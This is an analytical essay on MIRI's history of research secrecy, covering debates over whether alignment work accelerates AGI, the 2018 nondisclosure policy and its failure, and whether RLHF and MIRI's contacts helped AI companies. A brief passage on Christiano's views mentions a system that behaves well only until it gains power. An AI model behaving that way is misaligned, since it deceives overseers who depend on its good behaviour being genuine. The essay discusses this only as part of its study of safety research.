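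A paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of research time, so MIRI tried a quicker method for its next problem, how a reasoner could treat itself as part of the world it predicts. Yudkowsky wrote out his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into LessWrong posts. The problem was close to the second item on Muehlhauser's 2012 "safe" list.

MIRI also chose its public problems partly because other people could work on them. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that the Löbian obstacle might not be a real obstacle to AI. He valued it because it was a piece of Friendly AI that others could work on, and he found such pieces extremely difficult to separate out. MIRI had not selected its early publications for being close to a working AGI, so they are less worrying as a source of acceleration. For the same reason, they may have done less for safety than their number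 suggests.

### Dai's snowball

Dai thought MIRI had chosen the wrong subject to popularise. In the 2013 exchange with Muehlhauser, he repeated that early work on Friendly AI would probably do more harm than good, and added that the problem now looked even harder than before. He would have preferred workshops on strategy, in which he saw no downside. People who came for the mathematics might later take an interest in strategy, as MIRI hoped, but they might instead move into AGI research, as he had warned the year before.

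Dai was less worried about what Yudkowsky himself would build than about the field MIRI was creating. He thought its recruits would publish interesting papers, which would attract people who cared only about the technical questions. He asked what MIRI would do if it then decided that an attempt at Friendly AI was too dangerous, or that its activities were leading people to do unwanted AGI research: "How do you get everyone to stop?"

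Muehlhauser's main answer was that MIRI was too small to do much harm. He thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, or even of meaningfully speeding up AGI. He thought MIRI's value probably lay in what he hoped its research would show: what kinds of people the field needed, how hard the problems were, which problems MIRI could hand to outsiders, and which had hidden dangers and should stay secret.

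Neither point answers Dai's question. A non-profit with one full-time researcher could hardly speed up AGI by its own efforts, but if MIRI succeeded in starting an academic field, the field's effect on AGI would depend on how many people joined it, which MIRI's budget would not limit. Learning which problems are dangerous by working on them in open workshops also has a drawback, because the participants learn it at the same time.

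Muehlhauser also asked Dai whether he would rather have an AI with 120 points' worth of safety effort than one with 40. Dai was not sure. An AI whose goals are almost right could be worse than one that is indifferent to people, because a small error in a goal that concerns human experience might produce suffering on a huge scale. Muehlhauser had come to accept this possibility. He wanted somebody to analyse it further, but he could easily imagine that discussing it in much detail in public was unwise. So he was still prepared to keep some questions private, even ones that had little to do with how to build an AGI.

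He never replied publicly on how to stop the snowball. Dai was due in town a few days later, and Yudkowsky had suggested that the three of them talk in person. Dai also planned to attend a MIRI workshop, which one reader found odd given his reservations. Dai explained that he was human, had conflicting motivations and was really curious where the participants would take decision theory, which illustrated his own argument about why researchers do not stop.

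Muehlhauser reported that by the end of the year the workshops and articles had introduced many researchers to the subject but had led to less independent work than he had hoped. He had also found that people who approached the problems simply as mathematics could work all day on something very close to Friendly AI and produce nothing of value to it. This disappointed MIRI and should have reassured Dai a little, but a field that would take a decade to grow would have looked much the same after its first year.

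### A public field or a private project

On 27 October 2013, according to MIRI (2014), Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had a conversation with MIRI. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with a partner, or about producing "public goods", meaning results that anybody could use.

MIRI had not settled this internally. When it revised its bylaws early that year, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser compromised on a mission statement that allowed it to build a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary". In a post for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try, and hoped it would never have to. Yudkowsky had also softened his position a little. In the conversation he said the work did not necessarily have to happen in MIRI's basement, so long as whoever did it showed far more concern about safety than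 any existing AI project.

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was much too hard a problem for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics. He wanted it to become a field like string theory. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that he would like this plan much better if he could see how everybody could learn to build a Friendly AI without anybody having learned to build an AGI five years earlier.

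This is probably the best short statement of the case against open research. If a Friendly AI needs everything an AGI needs and more, a field that publishes all its results will learn how to build an AGI before it learns how to build a safe one. In the years between, everybody who reads the journals will be able to build the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky's estimate of how the work divided made the problem look worse. He expected about 10 percent of the work to concern how the AI decides what to value, and 90 percent to concern getting the rest of the AI right, so that its values survive as it improves itself.

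Karnofsky answered that people can agree to wait. He said there were precedents for recognising a technology as dangerous and holding back until everyone was ready, often with the government in control, and he wanted somebody to study how this had gone in the past. Yudkowsky recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to get nuclear chain reactions taken seriously had led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, but he doubted that such a letter would work again. Amodei believed that DARPA, the American military research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky accepted that officials could understand the dangers of biotechnology to some extent, but thought they could not understand AI.

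The disagreement over publication was therefore largely about whether governments or researchers would show restraint once they saw the danger. If they would, researchers working openly could develop the whole theory and spread the warning as they went; otherwise, each paper would shorten a race that nobody could stop. Muehlhauser described the dispute similarly, saying that everyone in the room favoured engaging with academics but that they disagreed about whether most of the problem could be tackled in public, given that somebody would use knowledge of Friendly AI to build an AGI.

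Amodei brought up a more extreme version of the concern. He and Steinhardt were trying to make science more honest, and he had heard Yudkowsky suggest several times that such efforts might do harm by speeding up AI relative to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to make that case about scientific debate in particular, but he admitted to mixed feelings whenever he read news of academic growth. Taken this far, the acceleration concern counts against almost anything that helps science work, so it can't help a small institute decide what to publish.

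### The agenda and logical induction

MIRI continued to publish after the conversation. At the end of 2014, Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its technical research programme in "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", which covered subjects including decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-modifying agents and how an AI might learn what people value. Around the same time, MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website where researchers could post partial results. MIRI was now publicly inviting people to work on decision theory and logical uncertainty, neither of which had been among the five problems that Muehlhauser described in 2012 as safe to explain.

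The best-known result of this period was "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released in September 2016. They described an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities each day as a separate process proves theorems. They judged the probabilities by treating each one as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A trader is a reasonably fast program that uses the prices each day to decide what to buy and sell. It exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that no such trader can exploit their algorithm's prices.

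This condition has several consequences. Take a series of ever more distant digits of pi, each too far away to calculate when the market sets its price but within reach later. If the market kept charging 20 cents for a ticket on a 7, a trader could keep selling tickets and make about 10 cents on each, without limit. The price must therefore settle at 10 cents, as long as no fast program can find a pattern in the digits. For a series of theorems that a fast program can list, the prices approach a dollar, often long before anyone could prove the theorems. In the limit, the probabilities also become consistent with one another, and the algorithm's beliefs about its own probabilities become accurate.

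Nobody could put the algorithm to practical use. It has to find prices that defeat an ever-growing set of possible traders all together, which takes an enormous amount of computation, and most of its guarantees are only that it will do well eventually. Soares had told Dai the year before that a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring AGI closer. This paper supplied much of that understanding but no program that an AGI builder could run. It did offer builders a precise standard for good reasoning with limited time, and perhaps an incentive to look for a faster method that came close to meeting it.

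## Why did MIRI stop publishing by default in 2018, and what came of it?

Before MIRI released "Logical Induction" in 2016, its staff tried hard to make sure the paper was not dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, admitted that this could look paranoid, since the paper had only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI went much further in November 2018, when it announced in an update signed by Nate Soares that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default".

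### What the policy covered

MIRI had earlier discussed case by case whether to publish. Under the policy, anyone who wanted to publish a result had to argue for it, and most results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to help safety in a specific way.

The policy mattered most for a research programme that had begun in 2017. That December, MIRI (2017) told donors that its picture of the strategic situation had changed, and that it hoped to hire about ten more researchers over two years, mostly software engineers. Most of the recent progress in AI had come from neural networks, which developers train by gradient descent, a process in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The finished network may work very well without anyone knowing how. MIRI wanted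 a different foundation for AI, one that applied just as broadly but that people could understand and direct from the start. It was also looking for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and experimenting with some specific alignment problems.

MIRI revealed these themes and that it wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. It said it would not distribute the technical details any time soon. It also said the new methods would not classify pictures of cats in the near future, so it was not claiming to have a rival to neural networks.

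Some work stayed public. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published "Embedded Agency", which recast MIRI's older agenda as the single problem of how to describe good reasoning in an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, agreed with MIRI that his research would be public by default. Researchers could also publish without much procedure if everyone working on a programme thought it should obviously be public. But MIRI warned readers more than once that its published work was not representative of its research as a whole.

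### Deconfusion

MIRI called the purpose of its research "deconfusion", which Soares described as being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was no better a mathematician than they had been, because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out.

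Soares thought that words such as "optimization" and "aiming" were similarly unclear when people applied them to AI. He could not say precisely how a person, who reasons about the whole world, differs from a chess program, which does not. He feared that developers could reach AGI without answering such questions, since evolution had produced human intelligence without any understanding of it.

On this view, "Logical Induction" mattered less for its theorems than for offering a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. Progress of this kind is hard to judge from outside, because people can become less confused without producing anything that works. Its danger is also hard to judge, because a clearer concept may be useful to anyone thinking about the same subject.

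### Could clearer concepts make AI more capable?

Soares used two comparisons to explain why he could not tell whether publishing would do harm. One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks the range a number must lie in. If a number is between 4 and 9, the computer reports that its square root is between 2 and 3. This protects the user from rounding errors but doesn't speed up the calculation. If MIRI's discoveries were of this kind, he wanted to spread them as widely as possible.

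The other example was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to think about their algorithms, even though it can't recognise a cat on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. A successful theory of how to direct an AI might similarly open up new lines of capabilities research, perhaps five or ten years after MIRI published the first step. Soares thought it very difficult to predict which other ideas a particular insight would make possible, so he favoured caution and delay, possibly for a very long time.

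Wei Dai made a similar argument in 2012, but Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, while MIRI chose to continue in private.

Soares added that the case for secrecy would be weaker if existing deep learning methods were already on the brink of AGI. MIRI's concepts would then have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their effect would come from direct use in making those systems safe. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and Soares did not want to commit to a course that was safe only if AGI was close.

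### Letting researchers think first

A less familiar reason was psychological. According to Soares, many of the researchers flinched away from ideas if they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas might help capabilities. Usually they hadn't, because it took so much effort. He thought they were avoiding a wide area that might contain most of the ideas MIRI was looking for. A promise of secrecy let them develop an idea and share it with colleagues, and worry about its dangers only if somebody wanted to publish it. He said this helped even when the worry turned out to be silly.

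His evidence came from retreats and from meetings where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Researchers, including Soares, reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. These reports are weak evidence for the benefits of secrecy, because a retreat also changes several other things. MIRI wrote in 2020 that much of the energy of small retreats presumably came from their novelty and limited length, though it suspected there were other causes.

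Attention was a related but smaller consideration. Soares said it was hard to appreciate how much effort goes into imagining other people's reactions without spending a long time in a closed room. He noted that people working alone or in remote places had often done the early work in a science, and that start-up founders often valued working in secret. These examples show that isolated people can succeed, but not how often they do, because histories seldom mention those who achieved nothing.

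### Nobody was waiting for the results

MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little by not seeing its research. Soares compared its work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with his intuitions about electromagnetism and diagrams of them. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed these into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. Writing up half-formed ideas also took time, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had done the research. Since MIRI was in a hurry, he preferred to spend the time on new work.

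If sympathetic readers could make nothing of logical induction, careless ones presumably couldn't either, which is in tension with the fear of helping AGI builders. Soares's answer, in effect, was that the danger lay in what the ideas might lead to years later. That is coherent, but the benefits to other safety researchers might also take years to appear, and he gave those less weight.

Keeping a result private also let MIRI decide later whether to release it to the public, another closed safety group, or a project with good security and a commitment to the common good. Soares acknowledged that waiting longer would leave others less time to build on a result and make it more likely that somebody would waste effort rediscovering it.

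### What had changed since 2012

In 2012 and 2013 the institute had given two reasons for secrecy: the danger implied by Muehlhauser's supervirus comparison, and the wish to preserve a lead. By 2018 it had dropped the supervirus comparison. Soares was worried about ideas whose danger nobody could yet assess, and he said that some of the fears might be paranoid.

MIRI still wanted someone to have a lead in 2017. Its account that year of how things might go well relied on some project having a big enough technological edge in AGI to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. The project would also need strong security, "research closure", trustworthy leadership and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI did not believe that any such project existed. It hoped to share its insights with leading developers, who were generally on good terms with it, and did not say that it would build the AGI itself.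 This partly answers the critics who had asked why an institute without a lead needed secrets, since MIRI might be keeping them for a project that had one.

Expectations about timing had changed too. In 2013 a staff member had talked about influencing whoever led the field ten to forty years later. By 2018 many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of progress in machine learning, and Soares wrote that haste was essential. The strength of the two main reasons for secrecy depended on when AGI would arrive. Preventing acceleration mattered most if AGI was far off, because other people would have time to exploit MIRI's ideas, while helping MIRI work faster mattered most if AGI was near. A person unsure about the date could accept both reasons, but someone confident that AGI was only a few years away had less reason to fear that publishing would speed it up.

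Soares also said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of its drawbacks, which had since become easier to bear. Other organisations were now doing most of the outreach, and money was less scarce.

### The expected costs

Soares expected the costs to be substantial and listed five of them:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and would have fewer chances to discover who worked well together.
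- It would do less to speed up the work of safety researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would create social friction and administrative work.

He planned to offset part of the first and was not very worried about the second. He thought MIRI would probably bear the others in full, but still predicted that research would go significantly faster overall.

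LessWrong readers were fairly sympathetic when Bensinger (2018) linked to the update in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for outreach and field-building, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about making research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem of walls inside researchers' heads from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea for one.

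Other readers worried about students and future researchers. The commenter TurnTrout, who hoped to write a dissertation on agents with limited ambitions, said it would be frustrating to duplicate something MIRI had already worked out, though he understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. Donald Hobson pointed out that the people who would make the important breakthroughs might not be researchers yet. He said a young person who might join MIRI in five years would learn from whatever it published now, and that even rough scraps would help, once MIRI was confident they were safe. His concern goes further than the first drawback Soares listed, because students who never see the ideas may never become good enough to recruit.

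John Maxwell argued for having several teams work independently. He cited NASA's practice of having three groups write the same software and having the spacecraft act on the majority result, since all three groups are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Private teams can be independent too, perhaps more so than public ones, but somebody eventually has to compare their work, and other teams can't notice a fatal flaw in work that is never disclosed.

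### Funding work that nobody could read

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker considering whether to fund MIRI, asked experts to review some of MIRI's papers. According to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, there were twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them from outside Open Philanthropy. After 2018 a funder could still have MIRI's public papers reviewed, but MIRI had said that these did not represent its research.

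Donations in 2018 reveal little about how donors viewed the new policy. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million that year, 12 percent less than in 2017, and the number of new donors fell by 27 percent. However, it announced the policy less than six weeks before the end of the year, and donations in cryptocurrency, which had soared in value in late 2017, fell by $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million in general support that year was an instalment of a three-year grant from 2017, so it does not show what the funder thought of the policy.

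By late December 2020, MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's share had risen from just over a quarter in 2018 to more than two-thirds. MIRI could clearly still raise money despite its secrecy. Secrecy may have made it more dependent on a large funder that could question the staff directly, though the share could also have risen because Open Philanthropy had more to give.

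### Working among secrets

The best-known account of secrecy from inside MIRI concerns the period before the formal policy. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 who contributed to logical induction, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a separate organisation that had taken over MIRI's rationality training.) She learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect them with anyone doing something similar.

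If the rule worked as Taylor described, it undermined one of the main benefits Soares later claimed for secrecy, which was that researchers could share ideas internally before worrying about their dangers. Researchers who aren't allowed to ask what a colleague is working on get fewer ideas from each other, and those on secret projects have to keep thinking about what is safe to say. Taylor's account cannot show whether this continued after November 2018.

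She also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, because they thought a real conversation about the subject would make AGI come sooner. This was an extreme version of the acceleration concern, since a forecast contains no instructions for building anything. Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard partly justifies it, because a respected forecast of early AGI might persuade companies to invest. But many others were already making such forecasts in public.

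Taylor linked this atmosphere to a psychotic episode she had in October 2017, which by her account also involved psychedelic drugs. She asked whether it was surprising that someone encouraged to think a blog post might destroy the world came to believe that her own thoughts could. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the main cause was a social circle outside MIRI, and that MIRI had been right to be concerned about her. Readers largely sided with him, although he admitted that he did not have hard evidence for all his points. Taylor reported in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that the score of her original post had dropped from over 200 to 61, while his comment had reached 382.

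Soares replied that he felt misunderstood in several places, and that another commenter's recollections more or less matched his own. The rule against asking is better supported than the rest of Taylor's account, because people who disagreed with Taylor explained or defended the rule rather than denying it existed. One person recalled that it grew out of the researchers' own discussions, which kept returning to whether a project's leader could keep its results, direction or even list of members private. In that account, the offer to consult an executive was a way to get everyone back to research.

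Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate whom MIRI funded, thought it very extreme to make people go through an executive because even a project's existence was considered too dangerous to mention. She wished supporters had known about the rule, and thought MIRI was overconfident in believing it could choose the right direction without outside criticism. Others replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need to know, since even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip. Those organisations usually know what they are protecting, whereas MIRI was protecting ideas that might not be dangerous, and it depended on its researchers having new ones. The same restrictions therefore probably hindered its work more, and protected less, than they would in a military or intelligence organisation.

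### The research "largely failed"

MIRI described its progress on the new programme in 2018 as steady and significant, though much slower than it would have liked. The public work did less well than expected. Garrabrant had predicted the year's progress in five areas of research, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest. His predictions added up to 12, but his later scores for the published results added up to 8. This was partly because MIRI kept more of its research private than he had foreseen, and the scores didn't count private work.

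In December 2019, MIRI (2019) expected to have twenty researchers by the following February. Soares reported that progress had been slower and the results less exciting than he had expected, but predicted that more exciting results would come before too long. He also said he felt a little less confused each week, and gave the example of noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

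A year later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also come to feel that the work was moving too slowly for the time remaining before AGI. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress that year than expected.

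By then MIRI was spending over $7.4 million a year, up from about $2 million in 2017, although this covered everything it did, including moving staff during the pandemic. The public results it found most interesting that year came from outside the failed programme. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, which treat the line between an agent and its surroundings as dependent on how one describes the situation. Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner can consider.

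### Does the failure count against secrecy?

Research this ambitious usually fails, so one failure is weak evidence about the conditions people worked under. Suppose the programme had a 10 percent chance of success if secrecy helps such research and a 5 percent chance if secrecy harms it. The chance of failure was then 90 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should, after the failure, put the chance that secrecy does harm at 0.95 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 51 percent.

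Soares's explanations are consistent with either view. An outside critic might have noticed sooner if the theory was wrong, saving MIRI some years, but would have made no difference if the subject was too hard. His prediction of a significant speed-up looks worse in hindsight, since MIRI gave up partly because progress was slow, but nobody knows how slow the same people would have been working in public. The older agenda is not a fair comparison because, although it also aimed at deconfusion, it relied on an unusual kind of mathematician, while the new programme needed engineers to build software for testing ideas.

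The failure also doesn't show that the fear of acceleration was mistaken. The programme produced no usable alternative to gradient descent, so secrecy probably kept little of use from anyone building AGI. But MIRI could not have known this in 2018, and ideas that fail to make AI safe can still be useful for something else. Only people who have seen the work can judge whether these ideas are.

Secrecy reduced what others could learn from the failure. When a public programme fails, its papers show the next group what has already been tried. MIRI published the themes of its research and a short list of possible causes of the failure, which is too little for an outsider to tell whether the approach deserves another attempt. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, later described a large research push as the right bet even though it had produced "(essentially) nothing". He dated it to 2020 and 2021,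 but he apparently meant this programme. He may well be right about the bet, but donors can't check that from what MIRI published.

### From withholding research to campaigning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, supporting some smaller projects and arguing with other safety researchers, but it didn't find a technical approach that its leaders believed in. In 2023 it made policy its first priority, communication in support of policy its second, and research its third. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. If governments would not agree to that yet, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

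Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive, explained the change early in 2024. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, and the abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of them even more pessimistic. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. The United States Senate majority leader had opened a forum at the Senate by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities and added a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run.

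Campaigning required MIRI to be more open with information. Taylor remembered people discouraging her in 2017 from publishing an AGI forecast, but in the 2024 announcement MIRI published a poll of its own researchers, whose median estimate was nine years. It now wanted the public to know how little time its staff thought was left, and it described candid communication as a good default.

Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to make itself more intelligent first, for example through brain emulation, and leave the problem to those smarter minds. Dai had urged a similar order in 2012, but he was worried that the research would speed up AGI, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people were not capable of finishing it.

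In September 2025 the two of them published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI tried to use the book's publicity to reach more people. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, Sabien announced that MIRI was giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

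## Did safety research in fact speed up AI capabilities?

MIRI now wants governments to halt the work of the leading AI companies. By some accounts, its founder helped two of those companies get started, and they train their systems with a method that safety researchers developed. Both points seem to support the acceleration concern, but neither proves that AI progressed faster than it would have otherwise. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed since 2000 without the research, so the evidence is mainly participants' memories and their guesses about what other people would have done in their place.

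### MIRI's mathematics

The institute's main technical worry was that a theory of safe AI might contain design ideas that careless builders could reuse. The systems that companies went on to build are based on different ideas. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Most of these models use the transformer, a design that lets the network weigh all the earlier words in a passage when it predicts the next one.

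Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's 2012 result about probability and truth and later joined OpenAI, defended his own safety research on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). The post set off a long argument, which touched on where these ingredients came from. One participant pointed out that ordinary language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer. Alec Radford of OpenAI then introduced generative pre-training, in which a model learns from general text before anyone adapts it to a particular task. According to the same participant, that work had nothing to do with alignment either.

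MIRI's theories had no obvious place in such a system. Gradient descent shapes the whole network at once, and programmers don't write a separate decision-making part where they could install updateless decision theory. Logical induction needs far too much computation to run inside a chatbot. Muehlhauser guessed in 2013 that the quickest route to AGI was through machine learning, and so far that guess looks good.

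Safety research may have contributed to capabilities in small ways. An engineer may have read a MIRI paper and thought about a problem differently afterwards, and people seldom record such influences. Still, the main advances came from elsewhere, which bears on the disagreement between Dai and Shulman. Dai's example supposed that work on decision theory made unfriendly AI 10 percent more likely. Although nobody could have been sure of this in 2012, the true figure was probably much smaller, because developers have made a lot of progress without the theory, unless later systems turn out to need it.

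### Introductions, inspiration and money

The institute's documented influence on AI companies came through its contacts and warnings. Venture capitalist Peter Thiel was an early funder of the institute (New Statesman, 2025). According to the Indian newspaper DT Next, Yudkowsky introduced him in 2010 to the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up trying to build advanced AI, and Thiel became its first major investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, now oversees Google's AI work.

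Hagey (2025) wrote in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early AI investments and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Hagey also gave a role to conversations about DeepMind's progress between Thiel and Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI. The 2010 introduction may therefore have contributed indirectly to OpenAI.

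Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done much to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with drawing him and many others to the subject. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to found OpenAI, a phrase that The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes too. New Statesman recalled that Altman also suggested Yudkowsky deserved the Nobel Peace Prize.

Altman's account is good evidence of what interested him, but weaker evidence about whether AGI will come sooner as a result. He also had some reason to exaggerate, since Yudkowsky wants OpenAI shut down and would find it awkward to have helped inspire it. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute the basic story. In their 2025 book they repeat Altman's claim and add that the DeepMind introduction, to Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg, happened at a conference the institute had organised. They list these among the effects of MIRI's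 work that they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". People do not usually invent facts that embarrass them, so the introduction is about as well established as anything in this history.

Its effect on the date of AGI is a separate question. Hassabis and Legg were already trying to build advanced AI when they met Thiel, and they might have found another investor in a month, in two years, or never. Even a two-year delay to DeepMind would not have delayed AGI by two years, because other people were working on the same methods. OpenAI is harder to judge. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI, it might not exist without him, though its researchers would presumably have worked on AI somewhere else.

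None of this influence depended on a technical result. Dai had feared that MIRI's mathematics would draw people who cared only about mathematics, but the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have responded to the institute's general message that somebody could build AGI and that it would matter more than anything else. Talk about strategy, which Dai had thought harmless, therefore also carried a risk. Limiting which theorems the institute published could not have prevented this, because the institute could not warn people about superintelligence without also telling them it was possible.

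One could argue that this worked out for the best, because if somebody was going to build AGI, it was better that they had heard the warnings than that it was a hedge fund or an advertising company that had not. The strength of this argument depends on whether the warnings changed what the founders did afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently think the warnings did not change the founders' behavior enough.

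Money from people worried about AI also reached the companies. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. A funder that took the risk seriously thus gave eight times as much to an organisation trying to build AGI as to one doing theoretical work on making it safe. The OpenAI grant was small compared with the billions OpenAI raised later, though early money can matter more than its share of the total suggests.

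### Learning what people prefer

The best test of the acceleration concern is a later piece of safety research, because companies certainly used it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. People read two of its answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the usual assumption is that a person will prefer A with probability

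1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. An answer one point ahead wins about 73 percent of the time, and one two points ahead wins about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The language model then repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers' program changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores the answers in place of people because people could never read so many.

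The main alternative to RLHF is imitation, in which people write good answers and the model learns to produce similar ones. RLHF requires less of people, who only have to recognise a good answer.

RLHF appealed to safety researchers because nobody could write down a formula for what people want. It is a practical method that roughly resembles one problem on Muehlhauser's 2012 list, deriving a utility function from human decisions, though it doesn't include a realistic model of human psychology. It also makes chatbots much more pleasant to use. The whole dispute arises because a model that does what its user wants is both a little safer and much easier to sell.

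### Why Christiano did it

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but it took until 2019, under Geoffrey Irving, who had started a larger team. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of its members began to put the results into OpenAI's products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before it released ChatGPT.

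In January 2023 he defended the work by arguing that researchers can't get far with the difficult problems of alignment until somebody has put the basic solutions into practice. He did not think RLHF would be enough for very capable systems, because people might fail to notice that an answer was bad, or a system might behave well only until it had the power to do otherwise. But more ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. He also thought that such failures were easier to study in real systems than to argue about, and that real examples would make it easier to persuade other researchers that the failures matter.

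He then answered the objection that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so hastens dangerous systems. He argued that other developers would have adopted something like it once it was worth money, and that imitation worked nearly as well in the meantime. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

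Christiano's remaining argument was that avoiding RLHF would create what he called an overhang. People would underestimate language models for longer and invest less in them, so progress would be slower for a while and then faster, when people discovered how good the models had become. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen late, when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind, so he thought slowing early progress would help little. He guessed that the overhang cancelled most of the benefit of a delay.

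A reader asked whether it would be even better if everyone then decided not to rush. The reader also doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment research easier, because it would also help reckless people. This objection is close to Dai's old view that time is valuable in itself. Christiano's overhang argument depends on people wasting most of the early years, and his own history suggests that they might. He admitted in the discussion that the follow-ups he had hoped for, such as debate, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He found this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, since researchers could have done something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

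Another reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. The reply was that most science has an effect only by getting something done sooner or differently, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. The reply is correct, but it also works against Christiano, because if starting a few years early is enough to make RLHF valuable, it is also enough to make it harmful.

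### A few days or a few months

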